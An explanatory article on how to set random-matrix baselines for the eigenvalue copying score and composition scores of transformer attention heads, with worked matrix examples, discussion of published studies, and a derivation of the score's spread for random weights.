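# Random-matrix baselines for eigenvalue and composition scores of transformer attention heads

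## Attention-head weight matrices and the need for a baseline

An attention head is a small component of a transformer, the neural-network architecture behind most current language models. It moves information from one position in a text to another, and four matrices of learned numbers determine what it moves and from where. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which computations a trained network performs, sometimes infer a head's role from these matrices without running the network. They commonly use two scores. The copying score measures how far the positive eigenvalues of one of a head's matrices outweigh the negative ones, and the composition score measures how strongly the output of one head lines up with the input of a later head. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced both scores and the practice of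 comparing them with random matrices.

Eigenvalue and composition scores need a baseline because random weights produce them too. A random matrix usually has some positive eigenvalues, and the matrices of two untrained heads align to some extent because they act on the same space. A trained head's score therefore means little without knowing what scores random weights produce and how much those scores vary.

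### The residual stream and the matrices of a head

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The length of this vector is usually called d_model, and it is 768 in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum of the original embedding and all the layer outputs so far the residual stream. An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one number, called a logit, for each possible next token.

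Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Each attention layer consists of heads that work in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the stream. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all. An MLP layer applies a nonlinear function to each position separately. The stream itself does no processing, so one layer can affect another only through what it adds to the stream.

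Because everything passes through sums and matrix products, the coordinates of the residual stream have no meaning of their own. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, leaves the model unchanged. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as having no privileged basis. A single entry in a head's matrix therefore cannot be interpreted by itself, and a useful summary of a head should be a number that does not change under such a rotation.

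A head works on vectors much shorter than those in the residual stream, with d_head = 64 numbers in GPT-2 small. The head multiplies x_i, the residual-stream vector at position i, by a matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies each vector x_j, at the same or an earlier position, by W_K to get a key. The dot product of query and key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64), is the attention score between the two positions. The softmax function exponentiates the scores for position i and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives the attention weights A_ij. A third matrix, W_V, turns each x_j into a value vector of 64 numbers, and the head averages these vectors using the weights A_ij. A fourth matrix, W_O, expands the result to 768 numbers, which the head adds to the stream at position i.

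The attention score before the division is x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j, and the output is the sum over j of A_ij W_O W_V x_j. The four matrices act only in pairs, and most weight-based work deals with the products W_Q^T W_K and W_O W_V.

| Matrix | Shape in GPT-2 small | Role |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q, W_K | 64 × 768 | turn a residual-stream vector into a query or a key |
| W_V | 64 × 768 | turns a residual-stream vector into a value vector |
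| W_O | 768 × 64 | expands the averaged values to the width of the stream |
| QK matrix, W_QK = W_Q^T W_K | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | turns two residual-stream vectors into an attention score |
| OV matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V | 768 × 768, rank at most 64 | turns the vector at an attended position into what the head adds |

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) describes the QK matrix as capturing where a head takes information from, and the OV matrix as capturing what it moves. The two are separable in a fairly strong sense. Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records all the attention weights, and then runs it again with those weights held fixed. In an attention-only model, leaving layer normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function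 of the input tokens, and the OV matrices carry everything the heads contribute.

Both products are large matrices of low rank, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. The OV matrix of a GPT-2 small head has 589,824 entries, but the head reduces its input to 64 numbers before producing its output. The matrix's rank therefore cannot exceed 64, and it sends at least 704 independent directions to zero. The split into factors is also arbitrary, since multiplying W_V on the left by any invertible 64 × 64 matrix and W_O on the right by its inverse leaves the head's behavior unchanged. This is a good reason to study the product rather than the factors. Because the product's rank is so limited, an unrestricted random 768 × 768 matrix is not much like it.

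### Eigenvalues, singular values, trace and Frobenius norm

An eigenvalue of a square matrix M is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Mv = λv. When λ is real, M scales v by |λ| and reverses its direction if λ is negative. Eigenvalues can also be complex, as they are for a quarter-turn rotation of the plane, which leaves no nonzero vector on its original line. The singular values of M are the semi-axis lengths of the ellipsoid that M makes from the unit sphere. They are never negative, and the largest is the greatest factor by which M stretches any vector. The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is also the sum of the squared singular values.

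The 2 × 2 matrix with rows (0, 4) and (1, 0) sends the vector (a, b) to (4b, a). It sends (2, 1) to (4, 2), twice the original, and (2, −1) to (−4, 2), minus twice the original, so its eigenvalues are 2 and −2 and its trace is 0. But it stretches (0, 1) to length 4 and leaves (1, 0) at length 1, so its singular values are 4 and 1 and its Frobenius norm is √17, about 4.12. Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches or shrinks vectors, regardless of the output's direction. Eigenvalues depend on the output's direction relative to the input, which is why a score meant to detect copying uses eigenvalues, while a score for the strength of a connection uses the Frobenius norm.

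Rotating the residual stream by R changes the OV matrix from W_OV to R W_OV R^T, but leaves its eigenvalues, singular values, trace and Frobenius norm unchanged.

The matrices AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues but can have different singular values. The nonzero eigenvalues of the 768 × 768 matrix W_O W_V can therefore be computed from the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_O, which is much faster. Elhage and colleagues later traced an error in one of their diagrams to a software library in which they had applied the same swap to the Frobenius norm. They suggest that whoever wrote the code may have carried the eigenvalue rule over to singular values.

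### Analysing weights without running the model

A weight-only analysis uses only the trained matrices. An activation-based analysis runs the model on chosen inputs and studies its activations, the vectors that arise inside it. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), a study of the image-and-text model CLIP, draws the same distinction and describes the need for large datasets as a drawback of activation-based methods. For example, an earlier method for describing CLIP's attention heads has to collect their outputs over an image collection such as ImageNet.

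Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, give further reasons to analyze heads without choosing inputs. A head can do different things on different texts, so any selection of inputs may miss some of its functions. Covering them all might mean running the model over its whole training corpus, which takes a lot of compute and is impossible if the corpus is not available. The examples that activate a head can also be hard to interpret and may mislead. Their method multiplies the OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding matrices to get a score for every pair of tokens, then checks how often, for instance, a country's capital is among the top-scoring tokens for that country.

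Elhelo and Geva also checked these scores against the running model, which gives some idea of what the weights miss. In Llama-3.1 8B, they correlated each head's score from the weights with the head's output on short prompts. For copying names, the correlation was 0.95 whether or not the head could attend to the surrounding words. For mapping a word to its last letter, it was 0.67 when they forced the head to attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when they let it attend normally. They conclude that a head may in some cases switch its operation with the context. The pattern fits *Circuit Insights* (2025), which presents WeightLens, a method for interpreting a model's learned features from its weights, and claims that it matches or beats existing methods on features that do not depend on context.

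An analysis of only the QK and OV matrices leaves out several parts of the computation, and softmax is probably the most serious omission. The OV matrix determines what a head would add if it attended to a position, but not whether it attends there. The QK matrix gives raw scores, and softmax converts each one to an attention weight that depends on the scores of the other positions in the same text. The same raw score can therefore produce nearly all of the attention in one text and almost none in another. Elhage and colleagues add that QK weights are not comparable between different query vectors, and that they see no clearly right way to normalise the weights.

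Layer normalisation is easier to handle. Before each layer reads the stream, it subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its spread, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. All of these operations except the division are fixed, so an analyst can fold them into the neighbouring matrices. The division scales the whole vector by a positive number that varies from input to input. This cannot change the sign of an eigenvalue, but it makes the sizes of paths through different layers hard to compare. When comparing two published scores, it helps to know whether each analyst folded in the learned weights.

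The MLP layers are a bigger gap. They hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and because they are nonlinear, one can't multiply weight matrices through them as one can through heads. Many heads also take input from MLP layers or feed into them, so Elhage and colleagues estimate that less than the remaining third of the parameters can be understood without the MLP layers.

Elhage and colleagues found that token embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. The Frobenius norm of an OV matrix does not account for this, so a direction that real text rarely uses counts as much as any other. A head's matrix also does not show what the other heads are doing, so a weight near zero may mean only that another head already does the same job.

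### The null distribution

The null distribution of a score is its distribution when the weights are drawn from a specified random model. A simple example of a score is the cosine between two vectors, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

If we draw two unit vectors at random in 768 dimensions, with every direction equally likely, and rotate the coordinate system so that the first vector lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's 768 coordinates add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/768. A typical cosine therefore has a size of about √(1/768), or 0.036. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average is 0, but an individual pair is practically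 never exactly perpendicular.

Suppose an analyst measures a cosine of 0.04 between a direction in one head's output and a direction in another head's input. This is no evidence of alignment, because about 27 per cent of random pairs have a cosine at least that far from zero, positive or negative (own calculation, treating the cosine as normally distributed, which is accurate in so many dimensions). A cosine of 0.2 would be evidence, since fewer than one random pair in ten million gets that far from zero. The comparison depends on the dimension of the space, and in three dimensions four random pairs in five get that far (again own calculations).

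A score that cannot be negative, such as the composition score, has a null distribution with a mean above zero. For example, the squared cosine of the same random vectors averages 1/768. An analyst has to allow for this mean as well as the scatter around it.

The baseline also depends on the number of comparisons. If we draw a random direction for each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and compare each with one fixed direction, about one head will have a cosine beyond ±0.097 by chance (own calculation, same approximation), so one such head among the 144 is not evidence of a real relationship. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a famous example of this error. In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found brain regions that predicted emotional situations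 because it did not correct for multiple comparisons.

The same paper collects cases in which interpretability methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, and proposes a general test. The test computes a score on the trained network and on B random networks, then counts how many of the random scores are at least as high as the trained network's. The p-value, which bounds the risk of a false alarm, is that count plus one, divided by B + 1. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, with 20 random networks and about 0.0099 with 100.

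In one of the paper's experiments, small classifiers labelled film reviews as positive or negative using only the internal vectors of BERT, a language model from Google. They did much better than random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them at any layer from classifiers that used 100 randomly reinitialised copies of BERT. Elhelo and Geva used a similar comparison to set a cut-off for attention heads. They count a head as implementing a relation when it gets at least 15 per cent of the token pairs right, a threshold they chose after trying several and comparing with randomly initialised heads.

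The baseline for a trained network depends on what the random model keeps. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that "[d]ifferent nulls answer different questions". On part-of-speech labelling, only BERT's middle layers scored above the randomised copies. The other layers also contain part-of-speech information, but much of this information is already available in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so the comparison isolates what the trained network adds.

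## The eigenvalue copying score

An attention head copies when attending to a token makes the model more likely to output that same token next. The full OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, describes this effect by mapping input tokens to output logits. It is the product of the unembedding matrix W_U, the OV matrix W_OV and the embedding matrix W_E. In GPT-2 small it is a 50,257 × 50,257 matrix, with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The entry in row i and column j is the amount that full attention to token j adds to the logit of token i, ignoring layer normalisation and later layers' processing of the head's output.

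The 2.5 billion entries are too many to inspect by hand, so Elhage and colleagues wanted a single number that would detect copying. Eigenvalues were a natural candidate because copying amounts to mapping a vector to itself.

### What a positive eigenvalue means

In a made-up vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" and "cats", suppose a circuit has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Attending to "cat" raises the logit of "cat" by 2 and that of "cats" by 1, and attending to "cats" does the reverse. The eigenvectors are (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1. Each is a weighted set of tokens. The set (1, 1) weights both tokens equally, and the circuit triples it. The set (1, −1) weights "cat" positively and "cats" negatively, and the circuit leaves it unchanged.

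The token "cat" is half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), so attending to it produces 1.5 × (1, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1), which is (2, 1) again. The eigenvalue 3 therefore measures how strongly the head copies what the two words have in common, and the eigenvalue 1 measures how strongly it copies the difference between them.

The same holds for any real, positive eigenvalue λ of a full OV circuit. When the head attends to a particular weighted set of tokens, it raises the logits of those tokens in the same proportions, scaled by λ. Elhage and colleagues suggest that such a set might be broad, like all plural words, or narrow, like the different capitalisations of one word. Most eigenvectors have both positive and negative entries, so there are usually two opposed groups, such as male and female words. Tokens in each group raise the logits of their own group and lower those of the other.

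A weighted set of tokens with a negative eigenvalue lowers its own logits. Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix M come in pairs, a + bi and a − bi, and each pair belongs to two weighted sets of tokens, u and w, for which Mu = au − bw and Mw = bu + aw. The real part a measures how much each set raises its own logits, while the imaginary part b measures its effect on the other set's logits, which is not copying.

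### The formula

The copying score adds up the eigenvalues and divides by the sum of their absolute values:

copying score = Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

The absolute value of a + bi is √(a² + b²). The imaginary parts cancel within each conjugate pair, so the score is a real number between −1 and 1. It reaches 1 only when every nonzero eigenvalue is real and positive. Multiplying the matrix by a positive number does not change the score.

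Elhage and colleagues call the score their eigenvalue-based summary statistic. The demonstration notebook for TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models created by their co-author Neel Nanda, gives the formula in exactly this form and credits it to their paper. The notebook calls the score "a bit of a hack" that seems to work well in practice.

Suppose a head has the eigenvalues 6, 3, −2, 3 + 4i and 3 − 4i. They add up to 13, and their absolute values (6, 3, 2, 5 and 5) add up to 21, so the score is 13/21, or 0.62. The complex pair contributes 6 to the numerator and 10 to the denominator. If the pair were two real eigenvalues of 5, the score would be 17/21, or 0.81, so rotation lowers the score even when the real parts are positive.

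The formula can be checked on real weights using a published spectrum. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) trains tiny transformers to identify which of two names appears only once in a sequence. For the QK circuit of one head, it reports eigenvalues of about −5.2 and 2.3 ± 1.6i and a score of −0.06. The formula gives −0.6/10.8, which is also −0.06 (own calculation). The head has size 4, so there may be a fourth eigenvalue, but it must be close to zero.

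### Computing it from a 64 × 64 matrix

Finding the eigenvalues of a 50,257 × 50,257 matrix directly would take a lot of computation. But at most 64 of them are nonzero, and the zeros add nothing to either sum. We can get the nonzero ones from a 64 × 64 matrix, using the same swap that reduces W_O W_V to W_V W_O. Let A = W_U W_O, which is 50,257 × 64, and B = W_V W_E, which is 64 × 50,257. Then AB is the full OV circuit, and BA = W_V W_E W_U W_O is a 64 × 64 matrix with the same nonzero eigenvalues.

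The documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix* includes a one-line proof that every nonzero eigenvalue of BA is also an eigenvalue of AB. If BAv = kv, then multiplying both sides by A gives AB(Av) = k(Av), so Av is an eigenvector of AB with eigenvalue k. This requires Av to be nonzero, which holds whenever k is nonzero, because Av = 0 would make BAv zero. Multiplying each 64-dimensional eigenvector v by A, which here is W_U W_O, therefore gives a token-level eigenvector. With this shortcut, the TransformerLens notebook computes the scores of all 144 heads of GPT-2 small in a few seconds.

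### The one-layer result

Elhage and colleagues first applied the score to a one-layer, attention-only transformer. It had 12 heads of size 64 and a residual stream 768 wide, like a single layer of GPT-2 small without its MLP. Many of the heads had mostly positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues concluded from a histogram of the scores that 10 of the 12 heads appeared to be "significantly copying". They seem to use "significantly" in its everyday sense, since they report no significance test.

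They compared this count with the expanded weights. For a chosen source token, they listed the largest entries in the QK circuit, which show where in a text the head would attend back to that token, and the largest entries in the OV circuit, which show which tokens it would then make more likely. Most of the examples showed copying: attending to a token raised the probability of that token and, to a lesser extent, of similar tokens, and the head attended to it from places where it could plausibly come next.

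Elhage and colleagues also found heads that copy less literally. The tokenizer usually treats " Ralph", with its leading space, as one token, but splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" when no space precedes it, as at the start of a paragraph. These heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". A person would call this copying, although the output token differs from the attended one.

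The inspection supports the count. The scores and the lists of large entries come from the same matrices, so their agreement shows that the score fairly summarises the weights in this model, but it is not independent evidence that the heads copy on real text.

### Eigenvectors that are not orthogonal

A head can have a perfect score and still lower the logit of a token it attends to. Elhage and colleagues raise this objection to their own measure and explain that this can happen because a matrix's eigenvectors need not be orthogonal.

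For example, the matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) sends (3, 2) to (6, 4) and (1, 1) to itself, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 1 and its copying score is 1. But its second column is (−3, −1), so if it were the circuit for "cat" and "cats", attending to "cats" would lower the logit of "cat" by 3 and that of "cats" itself by 1.

The result is possible because the two eigenvectors are only about 11 degrees apart. Neither points near "cats", the vector (0, 1), so combining them to make it requires large amounts with opposite signs, 3 × (1, 1) − 1 × (3, 2). The circuit doubles the subtracted part and leaves the other part unchanged, which gives 3 × (1, 1) − 2 × (3, 2), or (−3, −1). If the eigenvectors were orthogonal, each token's effect on its own logit would be a weighted average of the eigenvalues with no negative weights, so positive eigenvalues could not produce a negative effect.

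This problem can be arbitrarily severe, even with the same eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows (100, −99) and (98, −97) also has eigenvalues 1 and 2 (own calculation).

The example is a little weaker than it looks, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Attending to "cats" lowers the logit of "cat" more than that of "cats", so "cats" would become more probable in a vocabulary of these two tokens. Reversing the signs of the off-diagonal entries fixes this. The resulting matrix, with rows (4, 3) and (−2, −1), has the same eigenvalues, but attending to "cats" now raises the logit of "cat" by 3 and lowers that of "cats" by 1. The head therefore suppresses "cats" both in absolute terms and relative to "cat".

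*Coinductive guide to inductive transformer heads* (2023) overlooks this objection. It concludes that the OV matrices of copying heads are symmetric and positive definite because their eigenvalues are positive. Both matrices above have positive eigenvalues, but neither is symmetric. A 768 × 768 OV matrix of rank 64 also cannot be positive definite, since it sends a 704-dimensional subspace to zero.

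Elhage and colleagues describe a matrix with positive eigenvalues as "copying on average". They regard the eigenvalues as quite strong evidence of copying because all-positive eigenvalues seem improbable by default and the score agreed with their other checks. However, they don't treat the eigenvalues as proof that a matrix copies in every reasonable sense.

### Other definitions of copying

One alternative is the diagonal of the full OV circuit, where each entry is a token's effect on its own logit. Another counts how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. A looser version accepts a token that is among its own k most-raised tokens, which allows for variants with a different capitalisation or a leading space. Elhage and colleagues found that the diagonal entries were mostly positive in the models they studied and that all of these measures indicated copying, but they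 did not consider any of the measures fully robust.

The definitions can disagree even for two tokens, as these made-up circuits show (own calculations):

| Rows of the circuit | Eigenvalues | Copying score | Mean of the diagonal | Tokens that raise their own logit | Tokens whose own logit comes out highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| (4, −3), (2, −1) | 2, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
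| (4, 3), (−2, −1) | 2, 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| (1, 3), (3, 1) | 4, −2 | 0.33 | 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

In the last circuit, every token raises its own logit, so the circuit passes the diagonal test, but every token raises the other token's logit three times as much. The negative eigenvalue has eigenvector (1, −1), so the head reverses the difference between the two tokens instead of preserving it.

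The trace connects the definitions because it equals both the sum of the eigenvalues and the sum of the diagonal entries. The numerator of the copying score is therefore the sum of every token's effect on its own logit, and the score is positive exactly when that effect is positive on average. The score doesn't measure how evenly the effect is spread, so a few tokens with very large positive entries could outweigh thousands with small negative ones. The top-k count is less closely related to the trace, because it depends on how a diagonal entry compares with the rest of its column.

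The definitions differ more when a head copies some property of a token. In slightly larger models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, plurality and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose the right pronouns and verb forms. Such a head could have large positive eigenvalues for those properties even if the diagonal entry is the largest in its column for few tokens.

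The diagonal is more useful for finding out what a head copies. The blog post *an induction head in disguise chasing grammar in a character* trains a small character-level model on texts by Nietzsche and computes the copying score of its 24 heads. One head scored 0.615 and the next highest 0.35. The post first uses the top head's eigenvectors to look for the characters it copies, but the sizes of the embedding and unembedding vectors dominated them. Each eigenvector mixes all the characters, so there was no simple way to divide those sizes out. The correction is easy on the diagonal, where each entry belongs to one character. After this correction, the quotation mark had the strongest effect on its own logit, at 0.594, and the opening bracket also raised its own logit. The closing bracket lowered its own logit, so even the head with the highest score in the model suppresses at least one character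 that it attends to.

*ReDeEP* (2024), a study of hallucination in models that answer from retrieved documents, uses the trace instead of the eigenvalues, on the grounds that the eigenvalues of such large matrices take a lot of computation. Using the 64 × 64 matrix avoids most of that computation. The trace is also not a full substitute for the eigenvalues. *ReDeEP* treats a positive trace as a sign that more eigenvalues are positive than negative, but a matrix with eigenvalues 6, −1, −1 and −1 has a trace of 3 even though most of its eigenvalues are negative.

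*ReDeEP* calibrates its estimate with the Gershgorin circle theorem, which places every eigenvalue in at least one of a set of discs in the complex plane. Each disc is centred on a diagonal entry, and its radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. The discs can be too wide to determine the signs of the eigenvalues. For example, the matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but its discs cover the real line from −3 to 7 (own calculation). The problem is probably much worse in a circuit with 50,257 columns, where each radius is a sum of 50,256 terms.

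### Strongly negative scores

A score near −1 means that almost every weighted set of tokens lowers its own logits when the head attends to it. The effect on the model depends on where the head attends. Elhage and colleagues noticed heads with large negative eigenvalues in W_O W_V that attend mainly to the current token. Such a head writes the negative of what is already in the residual stream at that position, and they suggest it may be deleting information to free space for later layers. A head that attends to earlier positions would make the model less likely to repeat a token, as *Copy Suppression* (2023) found for a head in GPT-2 small.

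Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, found negative copying scores in the last layer of a three-layer transformer. They had trained it to continue sequences in which each vector is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a constant vector. The OV circuits in the last layer looked like a negative identity matrix and the QK circuits looked like a positive one, so the heads attend to vectors similar to the current one and subtract them. Their explanation is that the first layer overestimates the next vector, by adding between 2.1 and 2.5 times the previous one, and the last layer corrects the overestimate.

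### Variants in use

Papers use different names and formulas for the score, so two published values may not be comparable. Bhargav and Gu call the ratio the eigenvalue score. Adhikari calls it the fraction of positive eigenvalues, although it can be negative and is −0.65 for one of his QK circuits.

The copying score differs from a true fraction, the share of eigenvalues with a positive real part. For the list 6, 3, −2, 3 + 4i, 3 − 4i, the share is 4/5, or 0.8, and the copying score is 0.62. If the −2 were −12, the share would still be 0.8, but the score would fall to 3/31, or about 0.10, because it gives large eigenvalues more weight. The neutral points also differ, since a head with equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of the same size has a share of 0.5 and a score of 0.

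Many analysts leave out the embeddings and compute the score from the eigenvalues of W_OV alone. This version measures whether the head maps directions in the residual stream to themselves, regardless of which tokens they represent. The full circuit's small matrix, W_V W_E W_U W_O, differs from W_V W_O only by the factor W_E W_U in the middle, so the two scores would be identical if that factor were a positive multiple of the identity. The TransformerLens notebook reports that the two scores are highly but not perfectly correlated across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, and it does not explain the few outliers.

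The choice matters because a head may act differently on the vectors that occur in the stream. Bhargav and Gu found that the OV circuits in their model's first layer did not look like identity matrices. Yet when they plotted each coordinate of an input vector against the same coordinate of the output, the points lay close to a straight line, with an R² of 0.83 for real residual-stream vectors and about 0.60 for random ones. They conclude that the heads copy within the space of the embeddings and also write into the directions outside it, and they report that 84 per cent of the output, measured by length, lies outside. A random vector would have about 83 per cent of its length outside, because the stream has 128 dimensions and the embeddings span at most 40 of them (own calculation, assuming that they span all 40), so the 84 per cent is not evidence that the heads favour those directions.

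*Copy Suppression* uses a variant that replaces W_E with the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer for each token, on the view that this is closer to what a late head receives when it attends to a token. The 64 × 64 shortcut still works because the replacement also has one column per token.

How the unembedding is treated can affect any score on the full circuit. Adding the same number to every entry in a column changes no probability, since softmax ignores a shift that all logits share, but it changes the trace and the eigenvalues. For example, adding 3 to the second column of the matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) gives rows (4, 0) and (2, 2), with eigenvalues 4 and 2 and two positive diagonal entries (own calculation). Subtracting each column's mean before computing the score removes the ambiguity. In a real head with 64 nonzero eigenvalues, the effect is probably small, because such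 shifts add only a rank-one term to the matrix.

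## How the copying score is distributed for random weights

Elhage and colleagues expect a random matrix to have equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues, along with many complex ones. In a footnote, they compare random OV circuits to Ginibre matrices, square matrices whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with equal variance. The comparison is not exact because a circuit is a product of several matrices, but they report that the eigenvalues of their randomly initialised OV circuits appear to follow the Ginibre pattern.

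This puts the centre of the null distribution at zero, but it doesn't give the width.

### Why the average is zero

Suppose W_V comes from a distribution in which every matrix is as likely as its negative, such as one with independent entries symmetric around zero. Replacing W_V with −W_V changes the sign of every eigenvalue of W_V W_O. The sum of the eigenvalues changes sign but the sum of their absolute values doesn't, so the copying score changes sign too. A score of 0.3 is therefore as likely as a score of −0.3, and the average score is exactly zero.

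The argument's only assumption about W_O is that it doesn't depend on the sign of W_V. The argument also works for the full OV circuit, whose nonzero eigenvalues are those of W_V W_E W_U W_O. A random head's average copying score is therefore zero for any embeddings, including fully trained ones.

The sign-flip argument fails for a random model that ties W_V and W_O. If W_O is the transpose of W_V, changing the sign of one also changes the sign of the other, which leaves W_V W_O unchanged. This product has no negative eigenvalues, so every random head has a copying score of 1.

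Random matrices have as many positive as negative eigenvalues only on average. A single random matrix will usually have a small surplus on one side, and the width of the null distribution measures the typical size of that surplus.

### The circular law and the real eigenvalues

By the circular law, the eigenvalues of a large n × n Ginibre matrix spread evenly over a disc centred on zero in the complex plane. The disc has radius s√n, where s is the standard deviation of the matrix's entries. According to *The Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* (2021), Mehta and Silverstein proved the law for complex Gaussian entries, and Edelman proved it for real ones, the relevant case for a transformer.

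The Gaussian assumption matters little here. *From the Littlewood-Offord problem to the Circular Law* (2008) shows that the limiting distribution is the same for other independent entries with the same variance. It illustrates this with two 5,000 × 5,000 matrices, one with Gaussian entries and one with random signs. A model whose initial weights come from a uniform distribution therefore has nearly the same baseline as one with Gaussian weights.

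Real matrices differ from complex ones in one visible way, because some of their eigenvalues lie exactly on the real line. Edelman, Kostlan and Shub calculated how many to expect, and for large n the answer is about

√(2n/π).

For n = 64 the formula gives 6.4 real eigenvalues, but it is only the leading term, and the exact average is about 6.8 (own calculation). The remaining 57 or so eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs and tend to lie away from the real line, so a plot of many random spectra shows a disc with a dense line through it and thin gaps on either side. *How many zeros of a random polynomial are real?* calls the picture "Saturn-like". *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same leading term for matrices with entries of +1 and −1, so the leading term doesn't depend on Gaussian entries either.

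The real eigenvalues are spread evenly along the disc's real diameter, as *Around the circular law* (2011) notes for the Gaussian case. So three or four positive real eigenvalues in a head of size 64 are not unusual.

### How close W_V W_O is to a Ginibre matrix

Each entry of the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_O is a sum of 768 products, one for each dimension of the residual stream. A sum of so many independent terms is close to Gaussian, and any two entries are uncorrelated. The product of two random matrices can therefore resemble a single random matrix when d_model is much larger than d_head.

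The entries are not fully independent, however. If one entry is very large, the row of W_V that produced it is probably longer than average, which makes other entries in the same row of the product more likely to be large too. *The Product of Gaussian Matrices is Close to Gaussian* (Li and Woodruff, 2021) shows that for a square product, this dependence becomes negligible when the inner dimension exceeds a constant times the square of the outer one. In GPT-2 small, the outer dimension is 64, so its square is 4,096, well above the inner dimension of 768. The paper doesn't give the constant, so the result doesn't settle this case, but it is a reason not to treat W_V W_O as a Ginibre matrix for every purpose.

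Li and Woodruff distinguish the product from a Ginibre matrix using the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values. For the dimensions of GPT-2 small, this sum is on average about 4 per cent higher for the product than for a Ginibre matrix with the same entry variance (own calculation). The copying score depends on the trace and the sizes of the eigenvalues, which the Ginibre matrix approximates well.

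### The spread of the score

The standard deviation of the score can be calculated from the circular law, assuming that all entries of W_V and W_O are independent with mean zero (own calculation).

We can set the standard deviation of the entries of W_V and W_O to 1 because the scale cancels from the score. Each entry of W_V W_O then has standard deviation √768, or 27.7. By the circular law, the eigenvalues of W_V W_O fill a disc of radius R = 27.7 × √64, which is about 222.

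The numerator of the score is the trace of W_V W_O, the sum of its 64 diagonal entries. These entries are uncorrelated, so the standard deviation of the trace is √64 × 27.7, or about 222. This is the same as the disc radius, so the trace typically differs from zero by about one radius. The standard deviation and the radius match for any d_head and d_model, since both equal √(d_head × d_model).

The denominator is the sum of the 64 absolute values. In an evenly filled disc, the fraction of eigenvalues within distance r of the centre is r²/R², and the average distance is therefore

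∫₀ᴿ r × (2r/R²) dr = 2R/3.

The 64 absolute values add up to about 64 × 2R/3, or 43R. Dividing the typical size of the numerator by the denominator gives

standard deviation of the score ≈ R / (d_head × 2R/3) = 1.5/d_head,

which is 0.023 for d_head = 64.

This treats the denominator as fixed, which is reasonable because it varies little between matrices. Cipolloni, Erdős and Schröder (2020) prove in *Fluctuation Around the Circular Law for Random Matrices with Real Entries* that the sum of a smooth function over all the eigenvalues has Gaussian fluctuations whose size does not grow with n. Their variance formula gives a standard deviation of exactly one disc radius, R, for the trace, as above. For the sum of absolute values, it gives about 0.7R, which is under 2 per cent of the denominator's 43R (own calculations; the absolute value has a kink at zero, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover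 it). The score is therefore nearly normally distributed, like the trace.

| d_head | Standard deviation, 1.5/d_head | Range containing 95 per cent of random heads | Expected real eigenvalues, √(2n/π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.047 | −0.092 to 0.092 | 4.5 |
| 64 | 0.023 | −0.046 to 0.046 | 6.4 |
| 128 | 0.012 | −0.023 to 0.023 | 9.0 |

The eigenvalues of a random matrix repel each other, so they cover the disc much more evenly than independent points would, and large surpluses on the positive side are rare. This keeps the spread of the score narrow. If the 64 eigenvalues were 32 conjugate pairs, each placed in the disc independently, their sum would have a standard deviation of 5.7R and the score one of 0.13 (own calculation), more than five times the actual spread. The repulsion also makes the spread shrink like 1/d_head, whereas independent eigenvalues would give 1/√d_head.

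The result also isn't sensitive to how many eigenvalues are real. *The Eigenvalues of Random Matrices* describes an elliptical law for matrices in which each entry is correlated with its mirror image across the diagonal. The disc of eigenvalues flattens into an ellipse, and when the matrix is symmetric, every eigenvalue is real. Even then, the spread of the score is only 1.67/n (own calculation) for the standard symmetric Gaussian matrix, whose diagonal entries have twice the variance of the others. A head could therefore have only real eigenvalues and still score close to zero.

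### Wide heads and longer products

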